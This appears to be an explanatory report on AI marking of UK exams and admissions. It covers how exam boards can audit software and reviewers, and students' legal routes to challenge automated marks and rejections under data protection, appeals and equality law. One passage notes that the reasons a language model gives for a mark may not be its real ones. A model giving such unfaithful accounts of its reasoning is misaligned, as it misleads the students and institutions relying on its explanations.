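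Reviewers must be able to change a mark without having to argue for the change, but some of their changes will be wrong. If they correct 75 serious errors in the 5% sample but wrongly change 2% of the other 4,850 marks, they introduce 97 new errors. Williamson suggests that a second marker should look at any disagreement between the reviewer and the AI. Checking all 172 changes would take a second marker about 29 hours, far less time than the review itself.

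A human reviewer has to know the subject and be willing to accept the software's mark over a human one. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), a test of AI marking in engineering, 7.5% of the apparent software errors were in fact human errors, even though the researchers had met to agree the marks. But the software also rejected a correct expression because the student had written it in a different form, and a reviewer who could not do the algebra would have had no good reason to overrule it.

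Boards should record the software's mark, the reviewer's first mark, the final mark and the reason for any change. Recording these takes about 83 hours for the sample, at a minute per script. If the rate of serious errors is 3%, a reviewer who reads 200 scripts should encounter about six, and the chance of encountering none is 0.2%. A reviewer who never changes a mark is therefore probably not checking properly. Boards could also use the records to see whether software and reviewers disagree more often about some groups of students, which Williamson wants boards to monitor.

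If all the reviewers make few changes, the board cannot tell from the records whether the software is accurate or the reviewers are careless. To find out, it can plant scripts with marks it knows to be wrong, much as it already uses seeds to test examiners. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and find 75 real ones, the board can estimate that the sample contained about 150 real errors. The planted errors should include both harsh and generous marks and resemble the software's real mistakes, since reviewers would catch obvious ones too easily.

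If 25 reviewers each read 20 planted scripts, the extra reading takes about 83 hours, plus the time senior examiners spend preparing the scripts. Twenty scripts are too few to measure one reviewer's success rate precisely, because a reviewer who catches ten of them might have a true rate between about 30% and 70%. Across all 500 scripts, the board would know the average success rate to within about four percentage points.

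Rescoring a fixed set of scripts can also test the software, and it takes almost no computing. In the audit of essay scoring, upgrading to a newer version of the same model moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five changes the researchers had found between versions. Since it missed the fifth, a board would want a larger set for a national exam.

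## What students can demand and challenge under UK law

Suppose three people suspect that software made a decision about them. Farah missed a grade 4 in GCSE English language by one mark. Gareth, a psychology student at an English university, got 58 for an essay, with feedback that reads like a chatbot's. Hannah applied for a degree course late one evening and was rejected 11 minutes later. Data protection law gives all three some right to find out what happened and, if software alone made the decision, to have a person review it. But that person may not be free to change the result, and Hannah has fewer ways to challenge her rejection than Farah and Gareth have to challenge their marks.

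### When software has decided alone

The UK GDPR, the main data protection law across the UK, used to ban organisations from taking important decisions by software alone unless a contract made this necessary, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the ban with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

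The safeguards apply to a decision that is significant and solely automated. A significant decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A solely automated decision has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define that phrase, but organisations deciding whether it applies must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether a particular kind of check counts as meaningful involvement.

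The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. It was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account.

The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives "awarding grades" as an example of something that may have a significant effect. Farah has a strong case that the effect is significant, because students without a grade 4 in English usually have to keep studying it. Gareth's case is weaker, because if the essay counts for 5% of his degree, two more marks would raise his average by only 0.1. Hannah has lost a chance of a university place, which is probably significant.

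But the ICO does not treat every automatic result as a decision by the software. If a person has already set a simple rule, the software may only be applying it. An answer key for multiple-choice questions seems to fit this description. Hannah's rejection might fit too, if the course requires chemistry A level and she is not taking it. A language model that marks an essay or scores a personal statement evaluates the person's work, so the ICO would probably call its result a decision. A points formula like the one at St George's is harder to classify, because people set the points but the program assesses each applicant.

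For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a trained person to consider the relevant data before each decision takes effect, and to have the authority to change that decision. Only designing the system or entering the data is not enough. This standard would have weakened Ofqual's argument, in response to the 2020 legal challenge, that teachers and exam board staff had taken part.

Applied to marking and admissions, the draft guidance suggests the following results.

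| Arrangement | Solely automated? |
|---|---|
| An examiner marks every script and software looks for unusual marks | No |
| Software marks and a person reads every script before approving the mark | No, if they have the time and authority to change it |
| Software marks and a person checks 5% of scripts | Yes, for the other 95% |
| Staff approve a ranked list of applicants without opening the applications | Probably |

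If software marked one of Farah's GCSE answers and examiners marked the rest, people helped to decide her grade but not that mark. The draft does not explain whether the mark or the grade is the decision. Senior examiners also set the grade boundaries, but without considering Farah's own answers.

Buying scores from a company may not exempt a university from these rules. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. UK courts can consider that ruling but do not have to follow it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations already differ in how they apply the human involvement test.

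The EU's AI Act classes software that decides admissions or evaluates students' learning as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The UK has not copied these duties. They were due to apply in the EU from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Four rights after an automated decision

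If software alone makes a significant decision about a person, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The information a person receives about an automated decision must be about their own case. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation cannot simply repeat the general description in its privacy notice. It must explain how and why it reached the decision, and should include the factors that contributed. The reasons a language model gives for a mark may not be the real ones, so this requirement could be a serious obstacle to marking with a model alone, even at universities, which Ofqual's rules do not cover.

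Making representations means giving your side, including facts the software did not have. Hannah could explain that she was ill during her GCSEs. Human intervention means a qualified person reviews the decision and can change it. The ICO wants this person to see all the data the software used and anything the student has added. It also wants organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the software.

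The organisation must respond within one month, or three if the request is complex. Even a month may be too slow for an A-level student who needs a higher grade to keep a university place. The exam boards' priority reviews are a better option for such a student.

None of these four rights applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Suppose Gareth's lecturer spent three minutes on the software's mark and then approved it. If the university can show that this was a real review, Gareth cannot use Article 22C to demand another, even though the experiments on reviewers suggest that the lecturer could have missed a large error.

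The law sets extra limits on the use of sensitive data. An organisation generally cannot use software alone to make a significant decision that uses information about someone's health, ethnicity or religion, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets strict conditions about law, contracts and the public interest. A university would need to consider this before letting a program use disability or ethnicity to adjust applicants' scores.

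A student who thinks an organisation has broken these rules can complain to it and then to the ICO, or go to court. Organisations have had new statutory duties on handling such complaints since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026). The ICO can make an exam board follow the law but does not re-mark scripts.

### Access to scripts and marks

People can normally ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for what candidates write in an exam, so they have no data protection right to a copy of their answers. They can ask for their marks and the examiner's comments. If they ask before results day, the exam board must reply within five months of the request or 40 days of the results, whichever comes first.

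This exemption limits the right to be informed and the right of access, but it does not mention Articles 22A to 22D. On that wording, Farah could demand an explanation of an automated mark without being entitled to see the answer that was marked. This matters less for GCSEs, because exam boards supply copies of scripts through schools. But most university students do not see their marked exam scripts, according to HEPI's *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025).

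Students also have a right to get inaccurate personal data corrected, but it rarely helps with marks. In *Nowak* (2017), a case brought by a trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data. The court added that candidates cannot use the right to correct wrong answers after the exam, but that it could apply if two candidates' scripts were mixed up. A computer fault that gave one candidate another's mark would be a similar mistake.

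### Farah: a review and then an appeal

Farah's quickest route is a review of marking. Her school has to request it, and must have an internal procedure for students who want to challenge a refusal to do so. She has to agree first, because her mark could go down. In Scotland, students can appeal directly to the exam body.

The reviewer can change Farah's mark only to correct a marking error. Ofqual's rules define this as a mark that nobody could reasonably have given, for example because the examiner added up wrongly, failed to apply the mark scheme or made an unreasonable academic judgement. If the examiner gave a 7 and that was reasonable, the reviewer can't change it to an 8, even if they would have given an 8 themselves.

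This rule could leave biased marking by software uncorrected. Suppose a program marks students with a particular writing style one mark too low on each of ten answers, and every mark is just within the reasonable range. Each student loses ten marks, but a reviewer who looks at each answer separately finds nothing to correct. The rule works better when several examiners mark a paper, because their errors partly cancel out.

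If the review does not help, the school can appeal to the exam board on the grounds that a marking error remains or that the board did not follow its procedures. After that, the school can apply to Ofqual's Exam Procedures Review Service, which checks whether the board followed the rules but does not re-mark the work. If software alone had marked Farah's paper, her best argument would be about procedure, since Ofqual requires human judgement in marking.

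Data protection law could give Farah a different kind of review, and she would not need her school's permission because the right to human intervention is hers. The ICO also expects the reviewer to have "discretion and authority to alter the decision". A reviewer who could correct only unreasonable marks might not have enough discretion, but no UK court appears to have ruled on this. The exam board could reasonably argue for keeping its usual limit, because otherwise students marked by software could get an 8 where everybody else had to accept a 7.

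### Gareth: universities and academic judgement

Students challenging a mark have to start with their university's own appeals procedure. Universities registered with the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, must have fair and transparent procedures for academic appeals, according to a Department for Education answer published by Parallel Parliament. These procedures usually exclude disagreements about academic judgement. At Cambridge, for example, students can challenge exam results because of a procedural irregularity, prejudice, bias or inadequate assessment, but not because they think the work deserved a higher mark, according to the university's *Academic Judgment*.

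If the appeal fails, Gareth can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student complaints body for England and Wales. *Recent issues in OIA complaints and claims* (Glenister, 2019) explains that a university official called a Visitor often dealt with such complaints before the OIA existed. Scotland and Northern Ireland use their public services ombudsmen instead. The Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from considering a complaint to the extent that it is about academic judgement. Courts take a similar approach. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal treated what mark a student should receive as a question for academics rather than courts.

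The OIA's *Guidance on the Rules* defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". This normally covers marks and degree classes, but it does not cover whether the university followed fair procedures, what the facts were or whether there is evidence of bias.

No UK court or published OIA decision appears to have settled whether a mark produced by software is academic judgement. Gareth's university could argue that it is, because the definition depends on the question in dispute, and deciding what a psychology essay deserves requires expertise. On that view, the OIA should not interfere with the mark, whatever produced it. Gareth could reply that if an expert's opinion is essential and no expert gave one, the university has not exercised academic judgement. Cambridge's page supports him, because it describes academic judgement as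 the expertise that staff and external examiners draw on.

Gareth has the better argument, but winning it would not get him a 62. The OIA cannot decide what mark the essay deserves. It can ask whether the university's rules allowed software to mark, whether the university had told students and whether anyone read the essay. It can then recommend that an academic mark it, even if the university is right about the definition. The OIA's annual report for 2025 quotes a student whose dissertation mark rose from 57 to 72 after the OIA asked the university to re-mark it, following a marking boycott.

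If a lecturer approved the software's mark, the university will say the mark became the lecturer's own judgement. That would be hard to disprove without records. A log showing that the lecturer approved 40 essays in 20 minutes would be good evidence that nobody had really judged them.

Students may find it easier to challenge the decision to trust the software than the mark itself. Dickinson, in *Academic judgement?*, argues that "a great historian is not necessarily an LLM [large language model] expert". He is writing about universities that accuse students of using AI, but the point applies to marking too. The OIA does not protect opinions outside an academic's area of competence, and a psychology lecturer's belief that a chatbot marks accurately may well fall outside it. Dickinson also wonders whether academic judgement should protect rushed marking, since consumer law requires universities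 to provide services with reasonable care and skill. That argument could apply to a university that adopted untested software, but it would be a risky basis for a court case.

The closest published decision, in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), shows how difficult it would be to prove that software had been involved. An MBA student complained that their dissertation feedback was generic, and said an AI detector had found that software wrote part of it. The university denied using AI. The OIA gave more weight to the marker's account than to the detector, and treated the complaint about feedback quality as a challenge to academic judgement. Two people had marked the work, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The OIA might have decided differently if the university had admitted using AI.

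Gareth would therefore do better to ask his university for its records than to run his feedback through a detector. He could request the prompt, the software's output and any mark the lecturer recorded before seeing that output, to the extent that these are his personal data.

Almost all the AI complaints the OIA has received come from students accused of misconduct, according to the OIA's *Casework note*. Some of those students have won, and Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the OIA criticised universities for relying too heavily on detection software. The OIA expects people who decide misconduct cases to understand the software's limits and weigh its results against other evidence. It could reasonably expect the same of a university that uses software to mark students' work.

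Most students who complain to the OIA do not get what they want. It received 4,234 complaints in 2025 and took 81 days on average to handle a case. About 20% of the cases it closed ended in the student's favour, either because it upheld at least part of the complaint or because the university settled. It found 68% of complaints about academic appeals unjustified. Most of those complaints were about illness and other personal circumstances, so the figure is a weak guide to Gareth's chances.

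The order in which Gareth uses these routes matters. Another 20% of cases closed in 2025 were ineligible, mostly because the student had not finished the university's own procedure. The OIA will not consider a dispute if a court has already decided it or if court proceedings are continuing. But if a judge refuses to hear Gareth's case only because he could have gone to the OIA first, the OIA may still accept it.

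### Hannah: complaining about a rejection

The OIA cannot help Hannah because it does not accept complaints about rejected or badly handled university applications. UCAS cannot overturn the decision either. UCAS (2026) explains in its complaints policy that it is not an ombudsman and has no authority over other organisations' decisions.

That leaves the university's own complaints procedure, which may be narrow. Durham University's *Admissions complaints*, written for applicants to its partner theological colleges, covers procedural errors and maladministration but not disagreement with academic judgement. Hannah could complain that the university had used the wrong grades or ignored its published policy. If it called the rejection an academic judgement, she could ask which academic had made it. The university would find that difficult to answer after rejecting her in 11 minutes, unless she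 had failed to meet a fixed entry requirement.

Data protection law therefore matters more to Hannah than to the other two. If software alone evaluated and rejected her application, she can ask for an explanation and a human review without going through the OIA. The university would have to consider her application again, but it would not have to offer her a place. If the course had filled up by then, a successful challenge might get her only an apology or a place the following year.

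An applicant may not realise she has these rights if the university's privacy notice is vague. The ICO has found the same problem in recruitment. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* advises employers to tell job candidates how they use a screening tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. Although this advice is not written for universities, their applicants need the same information.

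### Discrimination claims

All three could also bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010, which covers exam boards, university admissions and universities' treatment of their students. Academic judgement would not excuse discrimination. The Act applies in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has its own discrimination laws.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. A program that took points off women, as the one at St George's did, would be an obvious example. Indirect discrimination is more likely with modern software. It occurs when an organisation applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The organisation does not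 need to have intended any harm.

First language is not a protected characteristic, but race is, and it includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. If software marked down Korean speakers, as in Gayed's study, Korean students could argue that it indirectly discriminated against them. An exam board would find such a gap easier to justify in an English exam than in a biology exam.

Students would not have to explain how the software produced the gap. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove that the test disadvantaged their group, but not why. A large enough difference in results could therefore be sufficient to challenge an opaque language model.

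The figures are harder to get, because Hannah's personal data would show her own score but not how the software treated other applicants. She could make a freedom of information request to a publicly funded university for acceptance rates by ethnic group, though it might withhold small numbers to protect privacy. A gap in these rates would not be conclusive if the groups had applied with different grades. If she established facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the university would have to prove that it had not discriminated.

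Disabled students can also ask for reasonable adjustments. In 2024 the High Court upheld a ruling that the University of Bristol had failed to adjust oral assessments for Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with severe social anxiety. Universities do not have to lower the academic standard, but they may have to change how they assess whether a student meets it. If marking software unfairly penalised a dyslexic student's writing, the student could argue that the software is only a method of assessment and that having a lecturer mark the work would be a reasonable adjustment.

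Students normally have six months to start a claim in the county court, or the sheriff court in Scotland. In England and Wales, the limit is nine months if they take the complaint to the OIA within the first six. A claim can be expensive and may not be worth it for one essay mark.

Universities also have a public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider the effects of their policies on different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the software confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from checking. A university that relied on a seller's assurances about marking or screening software could face the same criticism, even if nobody had proved the software was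 biased.
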